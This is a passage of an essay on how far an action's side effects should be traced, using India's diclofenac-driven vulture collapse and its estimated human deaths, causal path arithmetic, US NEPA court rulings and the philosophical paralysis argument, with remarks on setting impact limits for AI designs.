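Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) measured this first link in *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*. They tested 1,848 livers from dead livestock and found diclofenac in 10% of them. They used the concentrations, the size of a vulture's meal and the dose that kills a vulture to calculate that the white-backed vulture population should be declining by 80–99% a year. Road counts a few years earlier had shown a decline of 48% a year. The calculation is imprecise enough for the two figures to be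 compatible, and it suggests that the drug alone could explain the collapse.

A small proportion of contaminated carcasses can kill many vultures because each bird eats from many carcasses. Suppose 1% of carcasses contain a lethal dose and a vulture feeds every three days, or about 120 times a year. Its chance of surviving the year is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Vultures take five years to mature and lay only one or two eggs a year, so the survivors can't breed fast enough to make up for such losses.

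### Carcasses, dogs and dirty water

The middle of the chain is less certain because few people were measuring it. Frank and Sudarshan estimate from what vultures eat, about 5 kg a week each, that 40 million of them would have removed 10.4 billion kg of meat a year, the equivalent of 27 million cows. The evidence that carcasses piled up after the vultures declined comes mainly from reports of dumps on the edges of towns.

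Experiments elsewhere make this plausible. In *Vulture Exclusion Halves Large Carcass Decomposition Rates and Doubles Fly Abundance*, researchers in the American tropics kept vultures away from some carcasses, which decomposed about half as fast and attracted about twice as many flies as carcasses open to all scavengers. Other birds and mammals rarely came even to the open ones. Hill, DeVault and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of vulture exclusion on carrion consumption by facultative scavengers*, used 65 rabbit carcasses to test whether other scavengers can replace vultures. Frank and Sudarshan cite the experiment as evidence that other scavengers can't.

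Leftover carcasses could harm people in two main ways. They feed dogs and rats, which spread diseases such as rabies, and they pollute the water when people dump them in rivers. The Indian evidence for both is patchy. India began counting feral dogs systematically only in 2012. Areas suited to vultures had more feral dogs that year, but the same may have been true before the vulture population collapsed. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996, but the figures are national, so they can't show whether the rise happened where vultures had disappeared.

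Water records go back further. In towns in vulture areas, dissolved oxygen fell by about 7% relative to towns elsewhere, and faecal bacteria more than doubled. Rotting carcasses would cause both changes. But the monitoring stations reported irregularly, and bacteria levels often change that much from one year to the next.

### Estimating the deaths

Frank and Sudarshan could estimate the effect on human deaths without measuring every link in the causal chain. They compared districts that lost many vultures with districts that had fewer to lose. Nobody had counted vultures nationally before the collapse, so they relied on maps of where the three affected species lived. Their main sample contains 153 districts with complete death records from 1988 to 2005, 75 of them well suited to vultures and 78 less so.

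The method is called difference-in-differences. If the death rate rises by 0.6 per 1,000 people in vulture districts and by 0.1 in the others, the estimated effect is 0.5. This assumes that death rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the collapse. They did follow similar trends until 1993.

The preferred estimate is 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year between 2000 and 2005, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.79. That is a 4.7% increase on the national death rate of 10.2 per 1,000. Frank and Sudarshan put the toll at 104,386 deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. (Applying 0.48 per 1,000 to all 430 million would give about 206,000. The lower figure would make sense if about half of them lived in vulture districts, but Frank and Sudarshan don't explain it.)

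Livestock numbers provide the best evidence that carcasses were responsible. In vulture districts, the increase in the death rate was 0.62 per 1,000 larger where livestock were plentiful than where they were scarce. In the other districts, livestock numbers made almost no difference.

The estimated effect depends heavily on how one allows for differences between India's states. It is 1.26 per 1,000 without an adjustment for each state's trend and 0.48 with one. In a larger sample of 324 districts, the adjusted estimate is at most 0.26 and too imprecise to rule out zero, although in urban areas it stays above 0.6.

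In *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?* (2024), Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues reanalysed the data and argue that officials may simply have started recording a larger share of deaths. The objection is serious because the records missed about half of all deaths. Raising the share recorded from 50% to 55% would add about 0.5 deaths per 1,000 to the recorded rate, as much as the whole estimated effect.

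Better record-keeping could produce the adjusted result, though, only if it improved faster in vulture districts than in other districts of the same state. Dalvi and colleagues suggest this could happen because officials have been recording more deaths among nomadic herders, whose lands overlap with vulture habitat. That might also explain the livestock pattern.

Some of their other arguments are weaker. They found that districts with low recorded death rates at the start had the largest increases, and took this as a sign of better records. But random variation produces the same pattern, because a district with an unusually low count one year will usually have a higher one later. They also note that rabies and waterborne diseases declined nationally, but those diseases could still have declined more slowly where vultures disappeared.

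Dalvi and colleagues accept that losing the vultures may have harmed public health, but they think the data are too poor to say how much. Some harm seems likely, given how much meat the vultures removed, but the figure of 100,000 deaths a year is a rough estimate.

### Two measures of causal distance

The shortest path from the painkiller to the human deaths has four links. The drug affects vultures, vultures affect carcasses, carcasses affect dogs and water, and both affect human deaths. A cut-off at three links would exclude the deaths.

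Measuring distance by strength instead means including every path, not just the shortest. The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its links, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. For example, if each extra unit of carrion adds 0.5 units of dogs, and each unit of dogs adds 0.2 units of deaths, this path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If each extra unit of carrion also adds 0.3 units of water pollution, and each unit of pollution adds 0.4 units of deaths, the second path has a strength of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The total effect of carrion on deaths is then 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22.

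For a larger graph, one can put the link strengths in a matrix A, where the entry in row i and column j is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. The matrix A² then gives the combined strength of all two-link paths, A³ does the same for three-link paths, and the total effects are

A + A² + A³ + …

This calculation is exact if every effect is proportional to its cause and the sum settles at a finite value. If the graph has loops, the sum includes paths that go round them repeatedly, as spending did in the Kenyan villages.

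The strength of a causal link depends on the units, so a large harm can look small. Vulture numbers fell by more than 95%, while human deaths rose by 4.7%, about a twentieth as much in percentage terms. A rule that tolerated a 5% change in the death rate would have allowed this rise, which amounted to more than 100,000 extra deaths a year.

### Small changes in many variables

Even if every variable changes less than the one before it, the total change can grow. Suppose each variable passes on half of its change to three others, and no two variables affect the same one. If the action changes the first variable by one unit, the effects spread like this:

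| Links from the first variable | Change in each variable | Number of variables | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 27 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 81 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 243 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 59,049 | 57.7 |

Five links away, each variable has changed by only about 3% of the original change. This is within a tolerance of 5% per variable, but the changes in all 243 variables at that distance add up to 7.6 times the original change. Limiting each change doesn't limit the total, as with food additives.

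Adding the changes makes sense only if the variables have comparable units, as when each is one household's income. The example also assumes the variables all change in the same direction. If about half of the 243 households gained income and the rest lost it, the net change could be close to zero even though every household was affected.

The paths can also meet again. If all 243 ended at the same variable, that variable would change by 7.6 units. A vulture's risk of poisoning adds up similarly, because each meal is unlikely to kill it but it eats 120 meals a year.

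More generally, if each variable affects b others with strength s, the total change at the nth link is (bs)ⁿ times the original change. This grows with n if bs is more than 1 and shrinks if bs is less than 1. With three branches and a strength of 0.3, bs is 0.9, so the total shrinks by a tenth at each link. The changes at all the links still add up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 times the original change, and the first five links account for only 41% of that. With three branches and a strength of 0.1, the first two links account for 91%. A cut-off by number of links therefore works well only if the effects fade fast enough.

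### When effects do fade

The economist Herbert Simon described a common kind of system in which the effects of a change stay mostly within one part, at least for a while. Such a system is nearly separable (Simon's term was "nearly decomposable"), meaning that it has strong links within each part and weak links between parts.

Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose there are ten rooms of ten cubicles, and someone warms one cubicle by 10 °C. A few hours later, each cubicle in that room is about 1 °C warmer, while the other rooms have hardly changed. A few days later, every cubicle in the building is about 0.1 °C warmer. Ignoring the other rooms is reasonable for an afternoon but not for a week. The total heat never grows, because energy is conserved, but total deaths and incomes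 can.

Simon thought that most natural and social systems are nearly separable. In an economy, for example, the price of a product depends mainly on the prices of a few others. But he noted that consumer spending is an important exception, because it has strong links to most industries. Consumer spending is one of the ways the Kenyan cash transfers affected people who hadn't received them.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, give a precise condition for fading. They study networks of agents, such as traffic signals, that directly affect only their neighbours. Each agent earns a reward at every time step. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ as much as one now, where γ is a number below 1. Let Qᵢ be the total discounted reward that agent i can expect. The influence of distant agents fades exponentially if changing everything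 more than κ links away changes Qᵢ by at most

cρ^(κ+1),

where c is a constant and ρ is below 1.

They prove that this is always true when rewards are discounted, with ρ equal to γ. Influence takes at least one time step to cross each link, so a change more than κ links away can't affect agent i's rewards for the first κ + 1 steps, and later rewards count for less. For example, if γ is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, c is 10, which is also the largest possible total. Changing everything more than 50 links away can then alter the total by at most about 0.05.

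Discounting makes late effects count for less, but the effects may be as large as ever. It wouldn't have made much difference in the case of the vultures, because extra human deaths had reached roughly their long-run level by 2000, about six years after farmers started using the drug. If deaths count for 3% less with each year of delay, a death six years away still counts for 83% as much as one today.

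Qu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) that without discounting, influence may not fade with distance at all. They prove that it does fade if each agent's next state depends only weakly on its own current state and action and on its neighbours' states. The dependence is weak enough if, for every agent, the most that each of these could change the probabilities of its next state adds up to less than 1.

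The branching example meets a similar condition, because each variable has only one influence on it, with a strength of 0.5. The change in each variable halves at every link, as the theorem would suggest. But the condition doesn't limit the total change, which grows by half at every link. The total shrinks if the influences going *out* of each variable add up to less than 1, but in the example they add up to 1.5.

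### Why nothing replaced the vultures

Effects often fade in an ecosystem because something else compensates. If one scavenger declines, others may eat the carcasses it would have eaten. (Wages compensated similarly in the tuition model, undoing most of the rise in college attendance.) Suppose a species that eats 10% of all carcasses disappears, and other species eat 80% of its share. Then 2% of all carcasses are left uneaten. If the species had eaten 90% and others ate a tenth of its share, 81% would be left. Ecologists call a species a keystone species if its loss has a large effect on its ecosystem.

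India's vultures were like the second species. Dogs and rats leave much of the flesh behind, and their growing numbers create a new problem. People did little to compensate either. A farmer who buries a cow deeply pays for the labour, while the harm from dumping it falls mostly on others. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that a national network of incinerators for cows alone would cost about $768 million a year, roughly 1% of the value they place on the lives lost, but in 2020 very few cities had such an incinerator. Vultures had flown to the carcasses, whereas a modern carcass-processing machine in Delhi stood unused for years because nobody wanted its services.

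The estimated increase in deaths was also larger in urban areas, at 0.68 per 1,000 compared with 0.48 overall. Carcass dumps are often on the edges of towns, where many people live close together.

### What a cut-off would have needed to know

Somebody deciding in 1994 whether to ignore the painkiller's distant effects would have needed to know that some cattle die with the drug still in their bodies, that vultures eat those cattle, that an amount harmless to cattle and people kills vultures, and that nothing else would replace vultures in disposing of carcasses.

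Nobody knew the third fact until 2004. A causal graph based on what was known in 1994 would have had no arrow from the drug to vulture deaths, so it would have had no path from the drug to human deaths and no links to count. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* describes the drug's route to the vultures as "previously unrecognized". It also notes that diclofenac breaks down fairly quickly in the environment, so it lacked the persistence that makes some chemicals an obvious danger.

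A rule against predictable change would have failed for the same reason. An AI that knew only what was known in 1994 would have predicted the same number of human deaths with or without the drug. Unlike next month's storm, this effect was easy to discover, because feeding treated meat to a few vultures would have shown that the drug kills them.

Frank and Sudarshan suggest that testing chemicals on at least the keystone species might have prevented the collapse. An AI designer could copy this by setting strict tolerances for variables that many others depend on and that nothing can replace, however distant they are from the task. This takes much less knowledge than building a complete causal graph. Testers would have had to realize that vultures were worth testing, but not to foresee the rabies or the polluted water.

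Correcting the harm only after it appeared, as feedback does in a distillation column, worked badly here. India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, and the vultures' decline slowed, but many farmers kept treating cattle with doses meant for people. A safer drug, meloxicam, costs about the same but takes around four hours to work, compared with 15 minutes for diclofenac. The birds are now slowly recovering, according to Choudhary's *India's vultures need not just conservation programmes but also protected landscapes* (2026). As of September 2026, they were still missing from nearly 72% of their historically recorded nesting sites, according to Herald Goa's *Vultures disappear from 72% of nesting sites* (2026).

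## How US environmental review limits the effects that count

Nobody could have set a sensible cut-off for the painkiller's effects in 1994, because nobody knew the causal chain, but US courts have had to set cut-offs for projects whose causal chains are much better understood. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the likely effects and the feasible alternatives.

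NEPA doesn't forbid any effect. An agency that expects a project to destroy a wetland can still approve it, as long as it has studied the loss and can explain its decision, though other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, may still block the project. Lawsuits under NEPA are therefore largely about which effects an agency has to study. The word "significantly" in the statute loosely excludes small effects, and the Supreme Court has developed a cut-off for distant ones in three decisions.

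### Fear of a restarted reactor

The limit on which effects count began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Metropolitan Edison owned two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, one was shut down for refuelling when the other had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and many residents stayed away for days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the undamaged reactor closed while it considered whether restarting it would be safe.

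A residents' group argued that a restart would cause severe anxiety, along with physical problems such as rashes and ulcers, and that the commission had to study these effects. The commission refused. The D.C. Circuit sided with the residents, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

The justices accepted that mental health is part of health and that the harm might occur. But they read NEPA as covering only effects that have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. They compared this to proximate cause, which makes people liable for only some of the harms that would not have happened without their actions. A careless driver who hits a cyclist has to pay for the cyclist's injuries, but usually not for a business deal that a stranger missed because of the resulting traffic jam.

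In the residents' chain, the restart creates a risk of an accident, people perceive the risk, and the perception damages their health. The Court held that the risk "lengthens the causal chain beyond the reach of NEPA". But the chain from restart to accident to radiation to illness also has three links, and the Court called the effects of an actual accident, which the commission had already studied, "an entirely different case". So the number of links can't explain the ruling. The difference is that the residents' chain runs through people's perception of risk rather than through the physical environment.

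The size of the harm made no difference either. The Court gave the example of the government setting such strict standards for hospitals that many closed and patients died. It wrote that NEPA would not require a study of those deaths, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment.

Much of the Court's reasoning was practical. The commission would have needed psychiatric expertise it had no other use for, and would have struggled to distinguish people made ill by fear from people who only opposed the restart. In a footnote, the justices explained that courts have to draw a "manageable line" based on a law's purpose rather than on the causal chain itself.

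### Trucks the agency could not turn away

Starting in 1982, the United States allowed Mexican trucks only in a strip near the border. In 2001, President Bush announced plans to lift this restriction. Congress then barred the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from processing applications from Mexican truckers until the agency issued new application and safety rules, so Mexican trucks could not enter the rest of the country until it did.

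The agency studied the environmental effects of its rules but left out the trucks' exhaust. Public Citizen, which had challenged the two dyes, sued along with others. The Ninth Circuit agreed with them that the trucks' arrival was a reasonably foreseeable result of the rules.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The agency had to register any carrier that met the safety and financial requirements, and it couldn't overrule the President. Since it couldn't keep the trucks out, it could not have acted on a study of their exhaust. The trucks would not have come without the rules, but the justices held that this alone did not make the agency responsible for them. They relied on a "rule of reason", under which an agency decides how much to study based on how useful the information would be to its decision.

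In *The Supreme Court Decision To Let Mexican Trucks Roll*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs (2004) argued that the Court had misjudged the agency's power, because stricter safety standards would have changed how many trucks came and which ones, even if the agency couldn't exclude them all. At least 30,000 trucks stood to gain access, and 80–90% of the Mexican fleet dated from before 1994. In its own preliminary review, the agency expected some additional premature deaths from the exhaust. Because NEPA doesn't apply to the President, nobody had to study the exhaust once the Court had attributed it to the President's decision.

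### A railway for oil

Utah's Uinta Basin contains large reserves of a waxy crude oil, which producers haul out in heated tanker trucks over mountain roads. A coalition of seven counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to the national network, mainly to send more of this oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, published its environmental impact statement in 2021. The statement was more than 3,600 pages long, including appendices and replies to comments.

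The Board estimated that the extra oil would cause greenhouse gas emissions equal to 0.04–0.1% of the global total. The upper figure is about as much as Ireland or Sweden emits. The Board approved the railway but did not fully analyse the effects of the extra drilling and refining, because it regulates neither. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that those effects were reasonably foreseeable and cancelled the approval.

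In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit's decision. All eight participating justices agreed on the result. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to accept an agency's choice of where to stop tracing effects if it falls within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He also held that the D.C. Circuit had misread NEPA, because drilling and refining are separate projects from the railway, and a separate project breaks the chain of proximate cause even when it is foreseeable. He gave the Board's lack of authority over wells and refineries as a further reason.

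The limit doesn't depend on geographic distance. An agency may still have to study run-off that harms fish many miles down a river, but it doesn't have to study the housing that someone might one day build beside a new highway.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by two others, reached the same result solely because the Board's power is limited. Railways have to carry any cargo on reasonable request, the law favours approving new lines, and none of the 15 policies the Board must consider concerns what people do with the cargo. The Board therefore could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil. Oberman, a Board member, had thought it could, because producing more oil was the railway's "entire purpose".

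### Four tests that disagree

The three decisions mix at least four tests: how many steps away an effect is, whether anyone could foresee it, whether it depends on other people's choices, and whether the agency had the power to prevent it. The table shows the result of each test for four effects of the railway, with steps counted from the Board's approval.

| Effect | Links | Foreseeable? | Who else has to act | Could the Board refuse because of it? | Must the Board study it? |
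|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil from the embankments harms fish | 3 | Yes | Builder | Yes | Yes |
| Trains on the new line pollute the air | 3 | Yes | Builder, train operators, oil companies | Yes | Yes |
| New oil wells pollute the basin | 3 | In total, but not well by well | Builder, oil companies | No, according to Sotomayor | No |
| People burn the extra oil, which warms the climate | 5 | Yes, within a range | Builder, oil companies, refineries, fuel users | No, according to Sotomayor | No |

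Counting links can't reproduce the Court's answer. The wells' pollution is three links from the approval (approval, railway, wells, pollution), and so is the harm to fish (approval, railway, soil in the streams, fewer fish), so any limit on the number of links would include both or exclude both.

The climate effect of burning the oil is the most distant effect in the table, but it is easier to predict than some closer ones. The Board forecast how many wells the railway might add, but it considered the effects of unplanned wells speculative and couldn't say which refineries would take the oil. Uncertainty about the refineries matters for air quality near a particular one but hardly matters for the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever people burn the oil. The climate effect would therefore count under a rule against predictable change, like Armstrong and Levinstein's.

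The third test excludes effects that depend on other people's choices. It excludes drilling because oil companies will decide whether to drill. But the Board doesn't build the railway either, and trains will run only if companies choose to ship oil. If the test excluded every effect that depended on a later choice, the Board would have nothing to study. Kavanaugh avoids this by asking whether the choice belongs to a separate project, and admits there may be a "gray area", such as homes built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort. Drilling is hard to call a separate project when the railway's main purpose is to serve it.

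The U.S. Supreme Court treated other people's choices differently a few weeks later in *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. EPA*. California had required carmakers to limit emissions and make more electric vehicles, and fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of those rules. The producers' losses depended on what carmakers built and what drivers bought. According to a summary by Oyez, a legal archive, Kavanaugh wrote for a 7–2 majority that the producers could sue because the rules would predictably harm linked businesses. The two rulings answer different legal questions, so both can be right, but together they make it hard to argue that causation ends wherever another person makes a choice.

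The Board could have prevented the extra drilling by refusing to license the railway, but Sotomayor argued that it could not lawfully refuse in order to prevent drilling. The truck agency had less power, because it could keep the trucks out only for a failure to meet the requirements.

Neither version of the power test would help much with the strict rule. An agent free to do nothing can prevent every side change it would cause, so a cut-off based on that power excludes nothing. A cut-off based on permitted reasons works only if someone has already listed the effects the agent may consider, and the strict rule was meant to avoid such lists. Sotomayor also noted that an agency with more authority to consider and prevent environmental effects has to study more of them, so the test would exclude the fewest effects for the most powerful agents.

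### Delay and unstudied effects

The main argument for a cut-off is that unlimited review stops projects. Kavanaugh wrote that agencies afraid of being sued had produced longer and longer statements, and that opponents had used NEPA against wind and solar farms as well as oil projects. Builders gave up on some projects before starting them. The railway's backers applied in 2020 and had not begun construction when the Court ruled five years later. Congress had responded to such delays in 2023 by limiting most statements to 150 pages and two years.

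A duty to study side changes can therefore work much like a ban on them, even though NEPA forbids nothing. Cato Institute commentary on the ruling similarly complains that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating projects. Driggs, Thomas and Granier are lawyers who welcomed the ruling, and two of them had represented a mining association in the case. They cite an Alaskan gold mine where NEPA reviews and lawsuits delayed production by 17 years, but one example doesn't show how common such delays are.

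Supporters of the cut-off can also point out that other agencies will review the wells when companies apply to drill them. Those later reviews can reasonably deal with a spill at a particular well, but they are less suited to judging the wells' combined effects, because each agency sees only its own part and by then the railway already exists. Sachs made the same objection in 2004, warning that agencies would put on "bureaucratic blinders".

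The cut-off also applies unevenly to harms and benefits. The Board approved the railway because of its "substantial transportation and economic benefits". The railway was mainly for oil, so many of those benefits presumably depended on extra drilling, but the Board didn't have to analyse the environmental effects of that drilling.

Those effects may be the largest ones the railway has. A tolerance wouldn't necessarily catch them either, because 0.1% of global emissions would pass a limit of 1%. (The net increase could be smaller than the Board's estimate if the new oil partly replaced oil from elsewhere.)

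Readers of the impact statement could see the estimate because the Board had done more than the Court later said it had to. An agency can now leave such a figure out. A better compromise would be to require a rough range for any distant effect that might be large, and to leave the detail to the agency. Much of the extra work the D.C. Circuit wanted was detail, such as estimating refinery emissions in each region that would receive the oil.

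### After the 2025 ruling

Under the ruling, a court that finds an agency studied too few effects doesn't have to cancel a project's approval unless there is reason to think a fuller study might have changed the agency's decision. The D.C. Circuit had also found separate errors in how the Board studied extra trains on an existing line beside the Colorado River. Nobody asked the Supreme Court to review that part, so the ruling didn't settle that issue.

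Agencies have begun to rely on the ruling too. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses gas pipelines, has changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis, citing *Seven County* and earlier regulatory changes, according to Waters (2026) in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*.

The environmental law scholar Dan Farber writes in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that the law has become dramatically weaker in three years, and he finds it remarkable that people who want faster permits still make weakening it further a top priority. A Senate bill would send more challenges to agency decisions straight to appeals courts, though lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubt that this alone would guarantee faster results.

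In October 2026, the Supreme Court heard a dispute over the Air Force's plan to explode expired munitions on Guam. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to make a local nonprofit wait for Guam's environmental regulator to approve the plan before suing. The case concerns when NEPA applies and when people can sue, so it may not change the 2025 cut-off.

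## The argument that a ban on doing harm forbids almost everything

Courts could base their cut-offs on a statute's purpose, but moral philosophers have no statute to consult when they ask which distant effects of an ordinary act count against the person who does it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that widely held moral views on this question lead to the absurd conclusion that people should do as little as possible for the rest of their lives.

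The argument targets non-consequentialists, who think that whether an act is right depends on more than how good its results are. Most of them accept a constraint against doing harm. For example, they think it is wrong to kill one healthy person for organs that would save five others. MacAskill and Mogensen try to show that this constraint, as non-consequentialists usually understand it, must be mistaken because it would require people to sit motionless.

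### A drive to the supermarket

The first premise is that almost anything a person does can change who is later born. Driving slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of even a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. That child then affects the timing of other conceptions, so the effect spreads with each generation. MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos theory a distraction here, although *Chaos and Constraints* (Nye 2014) had based a very similar argument on butterfly effects.

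A single car trip might not change any conceptions. If people live for about 25,000 days and have one child each, a driver would have to shift the timing of about 25,000 days of other people's lives to change one conception on average. MacAskill and Mogensen give a figure of 700,000 days, but they also say that slightly shifting every day of one person's life is enough on average, which fits the lower figure.

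The people born because of the trip will do both harm and good. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in a thousand accidents are fatal, so a motorist has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident. If the trip leads to the birth of a hundred future motorists, about one of them will be in a fatal accident. The hundred people who would have existed instead would have had about as many fatal accidents, but with different victims. Over the centuries, the trip therefore causes many deaths and prevents about as many others.

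### Why the harms and benefits don't cancel

MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice to win one dollar. A low total saves a stranger's life and a high total kills a stranger. People who accept the constraint would refuse to roll, because a chance of saving someone doesn't make up for a similar chance of killing someone.

Two principles explain the refusal. The first, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. The second holds that reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. A case from the philosopher Philippa Foot shows why non-consequentialists need both. A driver can save five people from the incoming tide only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver should stop. The first principle doesn't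 explain why, because driving on would actively save five people as well as kill one, and the principle doesn't compare killing with saving.

Non-consequentialists could avoid the conclusion if doing good also counted for more than allowing it. Suppose it counted 20 times as much, and someone could either use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Saving the one would count for 20 and letting the five be saved only 5, so the person with the vial should save the one. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is clearly wrong, and conclude that doing good counts no more than allowing it.

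Suppose a death that someone causes counts as −20, a death that someone allows as −1, and a life saved as +1 either way. The driver expects 1,000 distant deaths and 1,000 distant rescues whether or not the trip takes place. Making the trip means causing them, which gives −20,000 + 1,000 = −19,000. Staying home means allowing them, which gives −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. The groceries would have to matter as much as saving 19,000 lives to justify the trip, even though the expected number of deaths is the same either way. A consequentialist gives a death the same weight whether someone causes or allows it, so both totals are zero and the choice depends only on the value of the groceries.

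Even saving a child's life wouldn't outweigh the harm, because the child and the child's descendants will cause many more deaths and rescues. Moving into a sealed bunker wouldn't help either, because buying and stocking it would affect other people.

### Does sitting still also cause harm?

One premise of the argument is that a person who sits still only allows the distant deaths. But if that person had gone out, different people would have been born and different people would have died. Sitting still might therefore count as causing the distant deaths too, which would make it no better than driving.

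The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's analysis supports this objection. Bennett considers all the ways a person could have moved and asks which fact about the person's behaviour is needed to explain an outcome. The person made the outcome happen if that fact rules out most of the possible movements, and allowed it if most remain open. Staying motionless rules out nearly every way of moving, so on this analysis anyone whose stillness explains a death made it happen.

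MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole future can depend on a person sitting still even if not every event in it does. Suppose sitting still leads to three events, and every alternative leads to two of the three, with each pair equally common. Only sitting still produces all three events, but each one would also happen under two thirds of the alternatives. The reply is weak because their own first premise implies that few deaths in the distant future would also happen under most alternatives. After enough generations, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to exactly how the person behaved.

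Their other reply is more convincing. Suppose Henry is in a sealed room. If he stays still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Bennett's analysis implies that Henry kills Bill by staying still, but most people would say that Henry lets Bill die. Suppose Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people only if he stays still. It is permissible for him to stay still and save the five, although killing one person to save five is usually wrong.

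Staying still can sometimes count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, and the person underneath will suffocate unless the one on top moves, staying put seems much more like killing. MacAskill and Mogensen think this case is an exception, though they admit they don't know exactly what makes it different. If avoiding causing things turns out to require something other than sitting still, such as following every impulse and never making a plan, they expect that to be almost as bad.

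In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) doubts that winning this dispute would help non-consequentialists. If every option causes harm, people should presumably choose the least harmful one, which could be extremely demanding.

### Harm that passes through other people

Most of the distant deaths happen only because other people later make their own choices. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested that the constraint might not cover remote harms that are "more directly traceable" to somebody else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader whose customer, a brutal dictator, will use the weapons to murder civilians. If the trader refuses to sell, the dictator will buy from a competitor. Refusing still seems right, and the natural explanation is that selling would involve the trader in doing harm, even though the dictator makes the final choice.

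An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, gives a better example for the other side. A motorist cuts in front of Eric, who is on his way to rob a bank, and delays him by a few minutes. The delay changes how the robbery goes, but the motorist hasn't harmed its victims. The essay suggests that a driver who causes one child to be born instead of another may also be blameless, since the other child would probably have led a similar life. The cases aren't quite the same, because Eric would have robbed the bank anyway, whereas someone who dies in a distant crash might otherwise have lived. But both drivers leave the expected amount of harm unchanged.

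The chain from the trip to a distant death is long and complicated, but that alone doesn't stop it from counting as doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a stage illusionist's box containing a machine with millions of hidden mechanisms. Pressing a button on top will somehow kill a person in the front row. Anyone who presses it kills that person, however many steps there are.

In a similar example from Nye, a rescuer can take either of two roads to reach five drowning people. On one road, the car will press down a platform and crush one person. On the other, it will start a device with hundreds of intermediate steps that crushes four. If only direct harms counted, the rescuer should take the second road, killing four people instead of one. A commenter on Chappell's (2021) blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* proposed giving less weight to less direct harms instead of ignoring them.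 Chappell replied that this would discount the death in the illusionist's theatre far too much.

These examples are strong objections to a cut-off based only on the number of links, but in each of them the person knows that the act will lead to a death that would not otherwise happen.

### Harm that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means here. Requiring certainty would excuse reckless risks, and no single probability threshold works either. Suppose a button brings a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. Someone about to press it should clearly reconsider on learning that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. Severity therefore has to count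 as well as probability, so the enormous number of distant harms have to be considered again. Nye adds that over a lifetime, the chance of causing at least one distant death is high enough to pass any threshold.

Unruh points out that the distant harms are foreseeable in one sense. Anyone can know that some people will die, though not who or when. Unruh compares this to spilling an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. Not knowing who will drink the water doesn't make the spill acceptable.

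But spilling the chemical makes poisoning more likely, while the trip to the supermarket makes distant deaths no more likely overall. So if Lenman's reply set aside only effects with no predictable direction, the trip would be permissible and the spill would still be wrong. *Bracketing Cluelessness* develops two ways of basing decisions on the consequences one is not clueless about, as an alternative to standard consequentialism.

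In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) question whether accidental harms and benefits balance, because they think harming people is easier than benefiting them and so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful. That seems right for a dropped brick, but it is less clear for a trip that replaces one set of unknown future people with another, because both sets will have accidents.

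### Harm that nobody intends

Chappell discusses a response to this problem that the philosopher David O'Brien suggested, which uses the Doctrine of Double Effect. This doctrine treats harm that someone intends, or uses as a means, as harder to justify than harm they merely foresee. If the constraint covered only intended harm, it would permit the trip, because the distant deaths don't help the driver get groceries.

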